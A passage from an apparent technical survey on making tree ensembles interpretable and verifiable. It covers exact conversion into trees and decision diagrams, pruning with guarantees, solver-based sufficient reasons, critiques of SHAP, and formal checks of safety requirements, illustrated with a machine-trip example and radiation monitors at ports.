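Finding the shallowest tree took 39 seconds for breast cancer and less than a second for each of the other data sets. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes for breast cancer. The time grew exponentially with the number of features but much more slowly with the number of trees. These forests were easier to convert than many real ones because the researchers had sorted each continuous measurement into ten bands before training. Each feature therefore had at most nine thresholds, while a forest trained on raw measurements may have hundreds per feature.

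A faster version of the method does not try to find the smallest tree. It samples 1,000 cells in a region and picks the split that best separates their answers. If all the sampled cells have the same answer, a solver either proves that the rest of the region has that answer too or finds a cell that does not, in which case the program keeps splitting. The resulting tree still matches the forest everywhere. The faster version took 0.28 seconds on average and produced trees about 20% larger. It also finished within a minute on a data set with 50 features and over 130,000 cases.

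### Empty regions and rare inputs

The breast cancer data cover 683 patients, and about 615 of them were available to train each forest. A tree with 2,279 leaves must therefore have more than 1,600 leaves that no training patient reaches. The forest still assigns a class to the cases these leaves cover, but that class is a by-product of how its trees happen to overlap.

Vidal and colleagues removed such leaves by working up from the bottom of the tree. If one side of a split contained no training cases, they replaced the split with the other side. This reduced the average tree from 567 leaves to 33. Average accuracy on new cases fell from 80.4% to 80.3%, though the drop was larger for breast cancer, from 95.3% to 94.6%.

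The pruned tree no longer matches the forest on every input, and accuracy on ordinary test cases is a poor measure of the harm, because few test cases fall in regions that contain no training cases. Some of these regions contain only impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man, and pruning them does no harm. Others contain inputs that are merely rare, which in a safety-critical system include faults and emergencies.

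The trip machine shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the training records happened to contain no machine between 80 and 85 degrees with vibration above 7. In the tree that starts with temperature, no records then reach one side of the last test on that path, so pruning removes the test. A machine at T = 83 and v = 8 keeps running, although the forest would have stopped it. In the tree that starts with vibration, the leaf for "v above 7 and T above 80" also covers hotter machines, so it contains records and the machine still stops. The two trees were equivalent and the same size before pruning, but pruning made only the first one unsafe.

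It seems better to use the empty leaves as a warning. The developer can list them, rule out the impossible ones with an engineer or doctor, and give the rest a cautious answer such as "trip" or "ask a person". The new tree then differs from the forest on purpose, so the developer has to test it as a new model. Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, avoid the growth by fixing the depth of the single tree in advance, but that makes the tree a surrogate.

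### Diagrams that share their branches

A tree often repeats the same series of tests in several places. A decision diagram stores each series once and lets several branches lead to it.

A diagram can be much smaller than the smallest equivalent tree. Suppose a machine has 21 alarms and a forest of 21 trees, each of which votes to stop the machine when its own alarm is on. The machine stops when at least 11 alarms are on. The smallest equivalent tree has 705,432 leaves, because it needs a separate branch for every sequence of results that leaves the outcome undecided. A diagram can merge branches that have found the same number of alarms on and the same number off. Each number can be anything from 0 to 10 while the outcome is undecided, so the diagram needs 11 × 11 = 121 tests.

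*Forest GUMP* (Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a free tool that converts random forests into such diagrams. The leaves first hold vote counts instead of classes. The tool starts with no votes, adds the trees one at a time, and merges any parts that have become identical. It replaces each set of counts with the winning class only at the end, because the winning class in each half of a forest does not always determine the overall winner.

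Standard diagram software treats every test as an independent yes-or-no question. It can therefore create a path that requires T to be both above 90 and at most 85, which is impossible. To remove these infeasible paths, the program records the conditions met so far and checks at each test whether they already determine the result. If T is above 90, for example, the test "T above 85" must succeed, so the program replaces the test with its "yes" branch.

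In one example, a forest of three trees that classify iris flowers had 39 nodes (tests and leaves). Adding up the trees' votes produced a diagram with 83 nodes. Removing infeasible paths reduced it to 43, and replacing the vote counts with the winning class reduced it to 18.

The diagram's shape depends on the order in which the program adds the trees, so two equivalent forests may produce different diagrams. To compare two forests, the program combines their diagrams into a third, whose leaves are labelled "agree" or "disagree", and again removes infeasible paths. If no "disagree" leaf remains, the forests are equivalent. Otherwise, each path to such a leaf describes inputs on which they differ. This could be useful after retraining, because an assessor who approved the old forest could concentrate on the inputs whose answers have changed.

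### Stopping the count early

The diagrams can be much larger during the conversion than at the end. Murtovi (2025), in *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles*, compared their sizes just before and after the final step for 19 random forests. In nine of them, the diagram was at least ten times as large before that step as after it, and in one it was 141 times as large.

Much of this detail is unnecessary. If a class already has 14 votes from the first 17 trees in a forest of 25, it has won, and how the other three votes split does not matter. Murtovi therefore replaces the counts with the winner as soon as no other class can catch up, which lets more of the diagram merge.

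The program can sometimes stop even earlier by checking how the remaining trees could vote under the conditions already met. In the trip forest, tree A votes to trip when T is above 90. Tree C is then certain to vote the same way, so the program can write "trip" after adding only one tree. The dissertation also describes shortcuts that estimate the likely winner from the training data. These can change the forest's answers, so a developer who needs an exact conversion must switch them off.

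A newer version of the method does not use the standard diagram software. It follows the first tree to a leaf, continues at the top of the second tree, and skips every test whose result is already determined by earlier tests. On average, this was 20 times as fast as the improved older method. One large forest took 20 seconds, compared with more than two hours using the original method. The newer version also handles boosted trees, for which it was 52 times as fast as an earlier diagram method.

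In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of trees. Murtovi also concedes that the diagrams for real models are often too large to inspect directly. Like the tree with 2,279 leaves, they are mainly for other programs to analyse.

### Removing trees without changing any answer

A developer can also keep the ensemble but remove the trees it doesn't need. Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, reweight the trees and try to set as many weights as possible to zero without changing the class that the weighted vote gives any input. Finding the smallest such ensemble is again NP-hard.

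The method alternates between two programs. The first finds new weights that reproduce the original ensemble's answers on a finite list of inputs. The second searches the whole input space for an input on which the original ensemble and the new, smaller one give different answers. If it finds one, it adds the input to the list and the first program runs again. If it proves that no such input exists, the two ensembles are equivalent.

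For the trip forest, the first program might select only tree C. The second would then return an input such as T = 88 and v = 3, where tree C trips and the forest does not. The method would end up keeping all three trees, because with only two trees of unequal weight the heavier one always determines the output, and no single tree matches the forest.

To find the weights, the first program can minimise either the number of trees kept or the sum of the weights. Minimising the sum does not always give the smallest ensemble, but it is much faster and usually comes close. Using this option, Emine and colleagues reduced boosted ensembles of 1,000 trees to 79 on average across 11 data sets, without changing any answers. The hardest cases took more than seven hours. On the credit data, 18 trees were enough whether the original ensemble had 200 or 1,000.

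However, each of those trees had only one test. With trees of depth three, the method kept 59% of the trees in a 200-tree random forest and 64% of those in an XGBoost ensemble of the same size. A forest of 118 trees is not much easier to read than one of 200, but it runs faster, other checks may become easier, and existing test results still apply. Those results do not carry over with older pruning methods. When the researchers set two of these methods to keep the same number of trees, the pruned ensembles agreed with the originals on only 83% to 88% of test cases.

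The guarantee covers the predicted class but not the score used to assign it. If a hospital later changes its risk threshold for admitting patients, the pruned ensemble may classify some patients differently from the original.

### Guarantees for only part of the input space

Requiring agreement on every input limits how much a method can remove. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) found that this requirement can force a program to preserve answers for impossible inputs, such as a wife who had never married and had 13.5 years of education but whose highest level of education was preschool.

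Their method requires the same answers only where data are likely. It fits a simple probability model to the records and uses held-out records to set a limit, so that a future input falls inside the guaranteed region with probability at least 1 − α. On a diabetes data set with 30 boosted trees, a guarantee for all inputs allowed 17% of the trees to be removed. This rose to 23% with α = 0.05 and 55% with α = 0.8. Even at α = 0.8, 98.3% of the answers to test cases stayed the same.

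For safety work, an unlikely input is very different from an impossible one. Only 2.1% of the invented readings for the trip machine have vibration above 7, so even with α = 0.05 the guarantee could leave out every strongly vibrating machine. The probability also assumes that future inputs resemble past ones, which can fail if a sensor breaks or the model is used in a new hospital. Yajima and Matsui warn that people could mistake the result for an unconditional safety guarantee. A developer could instead exclude only input combinations that logic or physics rules out, and keep the guarantee for everything else.

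*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer relax the guarantee for unusual inputs, close votes, or both. The program also creates new trees before it removes any, since a few well-chosen new ones may replace many old ones. For a forest of 100 small trees trained on credit data, the program needed 58 trees to match the forest on every input. When it could ignore inputs on which the forest's margin was at most 0.1, three trees were enough.

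Three trees with four leaves each have 12 rules in total, and another program could easily convert them into a single tree. As with a surrogate, however, a proof about the three trees does not apply to the original forest. If the three trees replace the forest, the forest's old test results apply to them only where the forest's vote was clear.

### How large a forest each method can handle

The table gives the largest ensembles for which these works report results.

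| Method | Where the answers match | Size reported |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest single tree (Vidal and colleagues) | Everywhere | 10 trees of depth 3 with up to 17 features, or 20 trees with 10 features |
| Decision diagram (Murtovi and colleagues) | Everywhere | Thousands of trees in earlier experiments |
| Pruning (Emine and colleagues) | Everywhere | 1,000 trees with one test each, or 200 of depth 3 |
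| Pruning for likely inputs (Yajima and Matsui) | In the likely region | 50 trees of depth 3, or 30 of depth 5 |
| Reweighting with a faster search (Akkerman and colleagues) | Everywhere | 200 trees of depth 5 or 7 |

The last row reflects a recent improvement. Emine's search looks for the input on which two ensembles disagree most, while the newer one accepts any disagreement. With a 20-hour limit, the newer search reached a full guarantee on all 11 data sets for forests of 100 trees and on 10 for forests of 200. The older search did so on 8 of the 11 for forests of 100 trees.

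The number of trees doesn't reliably predict whether a conversion will succeed. Depth matters more for pruning. When Yajima and Matsui increased the depth of 30 trees from two to five, the average share they could remove fell from 67% to 34%, and the time rose from 4 seconds to 16 minutes. At depth five, they could remove almost no trees for half of the data sets. When converting a forest into a single tree, the number of features and thresholds matters most, so a large forest that uses five features may be easier to convert than a small one that uses fifty.

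A developer can try converting the actual forest, but a search that runs out of time leaves the question undecided.

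## Giving a guaranteed reason for one decision

Some forests are too large to read or to convert into a single tree. An operator whose machine has just stopped, or a clinician looking at a patient's risk score, may still want to know why the model gave that answer. A program can find a sufficient reason for the answer without converting the forest. Unlike a surrogate's explanation, which can be for the opposite answer, a sufficient reason always explains the answer the forest gave.

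Suppose a model f gives the answer c for a case with feature values a₁, a₂ and so on. A set S of features fixes the answer if

for every input x: if xᵢ = aᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = c

S is a sufficient reason if it fixes the answer and would no longer do so with any one of its features removed.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The method for removing redundant conditions from a path in a single tree also works for a forest. The program starts with every feature fixed at its value in the case, frees one at a time, and leaves it free only if the answer cannot change. In a forest, the program can't check this by looking through the leaves, so it uses a solver to prove that the answer cannot change or find a counterexample. One pass is enough because later steps only free more features, so a counterexample that forced the program to keep a feature fixed remains valid.

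The trip machine stops at T = 95 and v = 8. The program first frees the temperature and holds vibration at 8. The solver finds T = 70, where only tree A votes to trip, so vibration alone does not guarantee the decision and the temperature must stay in the reason. The program then frees the vibration. Trees A and C both vote to trip at 95 degrees whatever the vibration, so the temperature alone is a sufficient reason. An operator who suspects that the vibration sensor is broken can therefore be sure that its reading did not affect this decision.

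An operator may also ask what would have kept the machine running, which a contrastive reason can show. This is a set of features whose values could change the answer while all the others stay the same, and from which no feature can be dropped. At T = 88 and v = 6 the machine stops. Temperature and vibration are each a contrastive reason, because the machine would have kept running at 85 degrees or less, or with a vibration of 5 or less. One wrong reading from either sensor could therefore have caused the shutdown, so the operator should check both. Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason, since otherwise the answer could change while the values that guarantee it stayed the same. In this example, the only sufficient reason contains both readings, so it overlaps with each contrastive reason.

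### Turning votes and scores into a solver's question

In *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) describe how to answer the question with a solver. For a forest that counts votes, they use a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which either finds true-or-false values that meet a list of constraints or proves that none exist.

The trip forest needs one true-or-false variable for each of its five thresholds. Some constraints keep these variables consistent, for example "if T is above 90, it is also above 85". Others turn each path into a vote, such as "if v is above 5 and T is above 80, tree B votes to trip". The last constraint requires at least two votes to run. If the program fixes "T above 90" as true, trees A and C must vote to trip. That leaves at most one vote to run, which contradicts the last constraint, so the answer cannot change. The calculation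 does not use the number 95, so the proof covers every temperature above 90, and the operator's screen can show "T above 90" as the reason.

Boosted trees add up scores instead of votes, and constraints on a sum of many decimal numbers are inefficient to write in true-or-false form. Izza and colleagues therefore use maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), in which some constraints must hold and others carry weights. The solver searches for the input that gives a rival class the largest possible lead over the original answer. If that lead is negative, the answer is guaranteed. With more than two classes, the program repeats the search for each rival.

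In the five-tree boosted model of the trip machine, temperature is again the only sufficient reason. The total never falls below 0.3 at temperatures above 90, so T = 95 alone guarantees the decision. A vibration of v = 8 is not enough, because the vibration trees add 0.5 but the temperature trees can contribute −0.7, so the total can fall to −0.2.

The solver can usually stop before it finds the exact maximum, because it only has to prove that the rival class's score cannot reach the predicted class's score, or find one input where it does. The 2026 paper also extends the method to forests that average probabilities, the kind built by the popular library scikit-learn.

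### Times and lengths

Izza and colleagues used an ordinary laptop to test vote-counting forests of 100 trees, three to six levels deep, on 31 data sets. The table gives averages for six of the data sets.

| Data | Features | Features in a sufficient reason | Time | Features in a contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 21 | 2.1 | 0.13 s | 1.3 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 6.0 | 0.04 s | 2.1 |
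| Breast cancer | 30 | 12.0 | 0.05 s | 4.6 |
| Spam | 57 | 18.2 | 0.11 s | 3.8 |
| Sonar signals | 60 | 36.0 | 0.09 s | 7.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 35.2 | 2.78 s | 10.6 |

The length of a guaranteed reason is more often an obstacle than the time needed to compute it. A doctor can take in two thyroid measurements at a glance, but nobody will learn much from a list of 36 sonar readings, even with a rigorous proof behind it.

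Explaining a decision by a boosted model with 50 trees per class took 3.2 seconds on average and 42 seconds at most. An older method took 17 seconds on average and nearly 25 minutes at most. Izza and colleagues recommend their approach for models with up to 100 trees per class, each up to six levels deep. They expect the encoding to become unmanageable at about eight to ten levels.

Contrastive reasons are shorter, and a program can search for the one with the fewest features. For the vote-counting forests, this search reduced the average from 3 features to 1.8 but raised the time from 0.3 to 1.6 seconds. For forests that average probabilities, the smallest contrastive reason had 1.7 features on average but took 18 seconds to find. That is fast enough for a clinician reviewing a case but too slow for an operator who has to react at once.

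### Listing the reasons with answer set programming

Takemura and colleagues extended their answer set programming method from single trees to ensembles. Users can get a different kind of reason by changing only a few of the logical rules that define a valid reason.

Two other kinds of reason take less computation to find. A majority reason guarantees the votes of more than half the trees, each taken separately. A tree-specific reason does something similar for boosted models by adding up the worst score that each tree could give on its own. Both guarantee the answer, but both can include unnecessary conditions. Suppose one tree votes to trip when vibration is above 5, a second when it is at most 5, and a third always. The forest's answer is always to trip, so vibration is irrelevant. A majority reason must still include a condition on vibration, because without one only the third tree's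 vote is guaranteed.

Takemura and colleagues compared their method with PyXAI, a SAT-based toolkit, on 20 data sets. The ensembles had 100 trees with a maximum depth of six, and each program had 100 seconds per decision. The table shows how often each program finished.

| Task | Answer set programming | PyXAI |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason, forest | 58% | 100% |
| One contrastive reason, forest | 100% | 61% |
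| All contrastive reasons, forest | 6% | 43% |
| All majority reasons, forest | 6% | 0.4% |
| One tree-specific reason, boosted trees | 21% | 100% |

The new method is therefore good for finding one contrastive reason, but a poor choice for finding the sufficient reasons that a safety engineer would most want. Memory is one of the main limits, because the solver first lists every combination of the rules.

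A tool can finish and still return a wrong reason. Izza and colleagues left PyXAI out of their comparison because a 2025 study, which several of them co-wrote, found that it sometimes returned incorrect or redundant reasons. They develop a competing tool, so a developer has good reason to check this independently. A second solver can easily check a returned reason, using one query to confirm that the reason guarantees the answer and one more for each feature in it to confirm that none is superfluous.

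### SHAP scores

Many people explain ensembles with SHAP, which gives each feature a score instead of proving anything. The score is the feature's Shapley value. For a model with m features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [avg(S with i) − avg(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term avg(S) is the model's average output when the features in S are fixed at their values in this case and the rest vary. The first bracket gives equal weight to every order in which someone could learn the features' values.

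If a trip counts as 1 and the readings are spread evenly as before, the model's average answer for T = 95 and v = 8 is 0.34 when neither reading is known, 0.40 when only the vibration is known, and 1 once the temperature is known. Temperature scores (0.66 + 0.60)/2 = 0.63, and vibration scores (0.06 + 0)/2 = 0.03. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's answer and its average answer, here 0.66, which makes SHAP a convenient summary. Averaged over thousands of cases, the sizes of the scores show which features a model relies on most, and an engineer might spot one that should not be in the model.

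But vibration has a positive score for a decision it could not have affected. The score also depends on which machines the average covers. In the 1,000 invented readings, the forest trips in 7.4% of all cases but in 11 of the 21 with vibration above 7. Using those averages, vibration scores 0.22, about a quarter of the total, even though the forest and the decision are the same.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) made this objection using a function of three yes-or-no features, which works like a machine with a main alarm, a backup alarm and a selector that sets which alarm can stop the machine. Suppose the selector is set to "main", the main alarm is off and the backup alarm is on. The selector and the main alarm are enough to guarantee that the machine keeps running. The backup alarm is irrelevant to that result but still scores 1/8.

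If both alarms are on, the machine stops. The selector and the main alarm together form one sufficient reason, yet the selector has a Shapley value of 0. An operator who trusted these values would conclude that the selector played no part. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there is a function and a case in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

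SHAP's defenders can reply that its definition guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the answer, whatever the other features are, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains. The backup alarm does change the answer when the selector points to it, so a score of 1/8 is consistent with that definition. The score measures how much learning the alarm's state shifts the expected answer on average, not whether the alarm could have changed this decision. Defenders could also object that the counterexamples are tiny artificial functions, an objection the critics themselves raise in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023).

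The first reply seems right, but it means that a score of zero doesn't show whether a reading can be ignored, which is what an operator most needs to know. The critics have softened their position too. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that Shapley values can stay if the scores are redefined. One way is to replace the average answer in the formula with 1 if the known features fix the answer and 0 if they do not. At T = 95 and v = 8, temperature then scores 1 and vibration 0. But each step needs a proof, and the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature.

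A separate problem is that SHAP software usually estimates the scores, because exact ones take too long to compute. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared these estimates with exact scores for decision trees on six data sets, the estimates put the features in the correct order in only 113 of 3,200 cases. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva still warn in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) that such methods can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions. It seems reasonable to use SHAP to find features worth investigating, and to compute a sufficient reason when somebody will act on the explanation.

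### Correct reasons that do not help

A decision can have several sufficient reasons. If a machine stops when at least two of its three alarms are on, and all three are on, then any two of them are a sufficient reason. Which pair the program returns depends on the order of its questions. In Takemura and colleagues' tests on breast cancer data, the decisions for which the solver finished had an average of about 48,000 majority reasons each. That is too many to read, and a single reason may give the false impression that the features it leaves out do not matter. A developer can have the program free the obscure features first so that, where possible, the reason uses measurements the clinician knows.

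Reasons can also be longer than necessary because the solver checks impossible inputs. At T = 88 and v = 6, the solver keeps vibration in the reason because the machine would run at T = 88 and v = 0. If no real machine can get that hot without vibrating at more than 5, an engineer can add this as a constraint, and temperature alone becomes sufficient. But if the vibration sensor comes loose and reads 0, the model receives an input that the constraint ruled out, and the guarantee no longer holds.

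Bassan and colleagues describe another way to handle long reasons, which is to require only that the answer stays the same with at least a chosen probability. This is risky when the exceptions are the dangerous cases. At T = 88 and v = 3, the trip machine keeps running, and the strict reason contains both readings. In the invented records, the forest lets the machine run in 760 of the 785 cases with vibration of at most 5, or 97%. With a required probability of 95%, low vibration would therefore count as a reason by itself, even though the other 25 cases are all machines above 90 degrees.

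Even a short, strict reason shows only why the model gave its answer, not that the answer is right. Suppose again that someone has reversed tree C by mistake, so it trips at 85 degrees or less. At T = 95 and v = 3, the faulty forest lets the machine run. The program correctly reports that low vibration is a sufficient reason, since with v at most 5 no temperature produces two votes to trip. An engineer who read "keeps running at any temperature because vibration is low" would see the fault immediately. But operators usually ask for a reason only when a machine stops, so the company should also have someone regularly read the reasons for a sample of decisions to keep running.

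## Proving that a forest meets a safety requirement

A sufficient reason covers a single decision. A safety requirement covers a whole range of inputs, including many that no machine has produced yet, and an assessor will usually want evidence for it before anyone switches the machine on. Engineers can get this evidence from similar solvers in five steps:

1. People who know the machine write down what the model must do, and for which inputs.
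2. A program translates the trained ensemble into constraints that a solver can handle.
3. The program adds the opposite of the requirement as another constraint, namely that some input in the range breaks it.
4. The solver looks for an input that satisfies all the constraints. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that none exists, it has proved the requirement.
5. After a counterexample, the engineers change the model or the requirement and run the check again.

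Suppose the trip forest must meet the requirement "trip if T is above 95". It would violate this requirement if T were above 95 and at least two trees voted to run. But trees A and C both vote to trip whenever T is above 95, which leaves at most one vote to run. These constraints contradict each other, so no input can violate the requirement, and the forest meets it.

For the requirement "trip if v is above 7", the solver finds a counterexample at T = 70 and v = 10, where trees B and C vote to run. The engineer can confirm it by running the forest on that reading, and then has to decide whether the forest or the requirement is wrong. The forest is wrong if strong vibration in a cool machine means a loose bolt, but if the vibration only means that the machine is starting up, the requirement was too broad.

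### Writing the requirements

A requirement has to state a range of inputs and a condition on the answers, using only features the model receives. The table gives several kinds of requirement, with the result of each for the trip forest.

| Kind | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on one feature | Trip if T is above 95 | Proved |
| Combination of features | Trip if T is above 80 and v is above 7 | Proved |
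| No false alarms | Run if T is at most 80 and v is at most 7 | Proved |
| Direction | A rise in T never turns a trip into a run | Proved |
| Small errors | At T = 88 and v = 6, an error of 2 degrees never changes the answer | Proved |
| Irrelevant feature | A change in v alone never changes the answer | Fails at T = 88, between v = 3 and v = 6 |

Requirements about small errors are usually called robustness requirements. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie just on either side of the boundary between two answers. Engineers therefore usually check robustness around recorded cases. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also warn that robustness and plausible output values are generally not enough to make a system safe.

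Robustness can even be undesirable. If the forest wrongly lets a machine run and is proven robust for that case, it also lets every similar machine run. Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore argues that a model should be robust where it is right and fragile where it is wrong, and suggests using this criterion to choose between equally accurate models.

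Gisolfi also observes that most research on verifying AI concerns general properties such as robustness, which specialists in formal methods can specify without expertise in bearings or pneumonia. The requirements that matter most for safety have to come from engineers and doctors, who may need help stating them precisely enough for a solver to check.

### Integer programming

Mixed-integer programming finds the smallest or largest value of a sum when the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph applied it to tree ensembles in 2016 to find the smallest change to an input that alters the ensemble's prediction. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoding, which has one variable for each test and one for each leaf.

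For tree A, let p₉₀ be 1 if T is above 90 and 0 if not, and let q₇ do the same for v above 7. The variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ show which of the rules A1, A2 and A3 applies:

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

a₁ ≤ p₉₀

a₂ ≤ 1 − p₉₀ and a₂ ≤ q₇

a₃ ≤ 1 − p₉₀ and a₃ ≤ 1 − q₇

The test variables must be 0 or 1. Fixing them forces one leaf variable to 1 and the others to 0, so the leaf variables can be allowed to take fractional values, which makes the problem easier to solve. Trees B and C get similar constraints. The additional constraints p₉₀ ≤ p₈₅ ≤ p₈₀ and q₇ ≤ q₅ keep the tests consistent with one another.

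The solver then minimises the number of votes to trip, a₁ + a₂ + b₃ + c₁. For temperatures above 95, p₉₀ and p₈₅ are both 1, which forces a₁ and c₁ to 1. The minimum is two votes, so the machine always trips. For vibration above 7, only q₇ and q₅ are fixed, both at 1. The solver can set all the temperature tests to 0, which leaves only tree A's vote to trip and gives a counterexample.

The solver can stop before finding the minimum if it can show that the forest never gets fewer than two votes. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that, for the same reason, checking whether a disturbance of a given size can change the answer is potentially much easier than finding the smallest disturbance that does.

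Another option is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines true-or-false logic with arithmetic. Each tree becomes a nested "if", so tree A is "if T is above 90, trip; otherwise, if v is above 7, trip; otherwise run". This encoding is simple to write, but solving it can be slow. On one of the models Chandra and colleagues tested, an integer programming solver took 0.8 seconds on average and an SMT solver took 19 minutes.

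### Searching through combinations of leaves

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, by Hongge Chen and colleagues, uses a graph that joins leaves from different trees if the same input can reach both. The method searches this graph for a clique (one leaf from each tree, all joined to one another) that gives the wrong answer. To save time, it can instead find the worst clique within each small group of trees and add up the results. The total is a cautious limit on the forest's worst output, because the groups' worst cases may require different inputs.

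Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built a tool called VoTE that follows one tree to a leaf, continues into the next tree, and tracks the region of inputs that could have taken this path. When the region becomes empty, VoTE abandons the path. At each split, it explores the smaller part first because that part is likely to become empty sooner. This made the search up to 12 times as fast as always exploring the same side first.

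Before this search, VoTE can use a shortcut called abstraction, which adds up the lowest score from each tree. If the sum is high enough, the requirement holds. The requirement may still hold when the sum is too low, because there may be no single input that gives every tree its lowest score.

Veritas, the tool described in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, uses such limits to guide its search. For example, the boosted version of the trip machine trips when the total of its five trees is above 0, and the requirement is "trip if v is above 7". When v is above 7, the two vibration trees contribute 0.5. If T is above 85, the temperature trees add at least 0.3, so the total is at least 0.8 and Veritas can skip those inputs. If T is at most 85, the temperature trees may add as little as −0.7, so Veritas searches there first and soon finds a total of −0.2 at T = 70, which violates the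 requirement. An engineer can stop Veritas early and still get limits on the worst case.

### Counting votes with true-or-false logic

For forests that vote, Gisolfi's Tree Ensemble Accreditor uses a SAT solver, which requires the majority vote to be written in true-or-false form. Listing every possible majority is impractical because a forest of 101 trees has about 2 × 10²⁹ different sets of 51 trees. The Accreditor instead keeps a running count with variables such as "at least 3 of the first 10 trees vote to run". This variable is true if at least three of the first nine trees vote to run, or if two of them do and the tenth tree does too. About 5,000 such variables are enough for 101 trees.

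Gisolfi compared the Accreditor with VoTE on forests that use six inputs to predict whether two vehicles will collide. VoTE was faster on deep forests of 20 trees, but the Accreditor was faster with 25 trees. At a depth of 20, the Accreditor checked 3,000 test cases in 33 minutes, while VoTE took 42 minutes.

The difference was much greater for handwritten digits, where each image has 784 pixels. VoTE could handle noise only within a 5 × 5 pixel window at a time, while the Accreditor could handle a change of one brightness level in every pixel at once. The choice of requirement greatly affected the results. VoTE found a forest of 25 trees of depth 20 robust on 84% of test images, and the Accreditor found a similar forest robust on only 33%, although both forests classified about 96% of images correctly.

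### Vehicles at the border

Gisolfi also used the Accreditor on models for radiation monitors at US ports of entry. The monitors scan passing vehicles and have to distinguish dangerous sources from harmless radioactive cargo. A smuggler could choose the vehicle, so physicists wanted to know whether changing only the vehicle's characteristics could change a model's answer from "dangerous" to "safe".

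Six models, each with more than 300 features, were right on 98.6% to 98.7% of test cases. For each of about 100,000 test cases, the Accreditor let around ten vehicle features vary by up to three standard deviations and kept everything else fixed. The roughly 600,000 checks took less than 90 minutes in total on 88 processors.

Three of the six models never changed their answer. The other three, including the most accurate, did so in about 2 to 44 of every 100,000 cases. In one counterexample, a model correctly flagged a source but would have missed it in a slightly smaller vehicle with slightly less cargo. The three models that passed shared a set of features and training settings that the others did not, so the physicists knew how to train the next one.

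Choosing one of the models that passed lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the proofs hold only for inputs close to the 100,000 test cases, so they don't rule out that a smuggler could change vehicles to hide a source unlike any in those cases.

### Sensitivity to one feature

To check whether a model is sensitive to chosen features, a solver searches for two inputs that differ only in those features but get different answers. If no such pair exists, the model is not sensitive to them. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, add a minimum gap so that the search ignores answers that barely change. With a gap of 0.15 on either side of 0.5, a pair counts only if the model gives one input a probability of at least 65% and the other at most 35%. For a boosted model, this means scores of at least 0.62 and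 at most −0.62, since ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62.

In the boosted trip model, a change in vibration at T = 88 can move the total from −0.3 to 0.8, which changes the answer. But no change in vibration, at any temperature, can move the total from −0.62 or less to 0.62 or more. The model is therefore sensitive to vibration, but not with a gap of 0.15.

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking sensitivity is NP-hard even if every tree has only one test. Suppose three trees add 3, 5 and 8 to the total when their switches are on, and a fourth subtracts 10.5 when its switch is on and 11.5 when it is off. The fourth switch changes the sign of the total only if the other trees add exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. Checking sensitivity to that switch therefore means finding out whether some of the other trees' numbers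 add up to 11.

Ahmad and colleagues use a pseudo-Boolean solver, which handles weighted sums of true-or-false variables. The solver only accepts whole numbers, so their program multiplies the scores by a large constant and rounds them in the direction that makes a violation easier to find. If the solver finds no violation, this proves that the model is not sensitive at that gap. Any violation it does find may be due to rounding, so the engineer should check it by running both inputs through the real model.

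Solvers often return inputs that look nothing like real data. For a model that classifies images of digits, Varshney and colleagues show two meaningless smudges, one classified as a 3 and the other as an 8. Their program can instead search for pairs close to the training data, and it found a pair in which both images clearly look like a 3 but the model classifies one as an 8. Restricting the search this way helps engineers decide what to fix first. For a safety requirement, they should also run the unrestricted search, because a broken sensor can produce readings unlike any in the training data.

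One counterexample also does not show how common the problem is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate how many cells contain a sensitive input, with a guaranteed limit on the error. In the trip forest, a change in vibration can alter the answer in six of the 12 cells, those with T between 80 and 90. These six cells contain only 108 of the 1,000 invented readings, so the share of cells affected can differ greatly from the share of real cases affected.

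### Glitches

Chandra and colleagues look for a different fault, which they call a glitch. As one feature rises slightly, the answer changes and then changes back. For example, a college might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65.

The size of a glitch is the smaller of the two opposite jumps in the model's output, divided by the distance between the outer inputs. If the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and returns to 0.5 while a feature rises by 0.02, the size is 0.4/0.02 = 20. If the same fall and rise happen over 0.8, the size is 0.5. The test is therefore useful for features such as blood pressure, where risk should fall and then rise as the feature increases, but not within a few units. A model that is monotone in a feature has no glitches in that feature.

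In a boosted model for breast cancer, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then jumped back when one measure of cell irregularity rose slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. A doctor can recognise such a fault at once but would be unlikely to find it by reading the trees.

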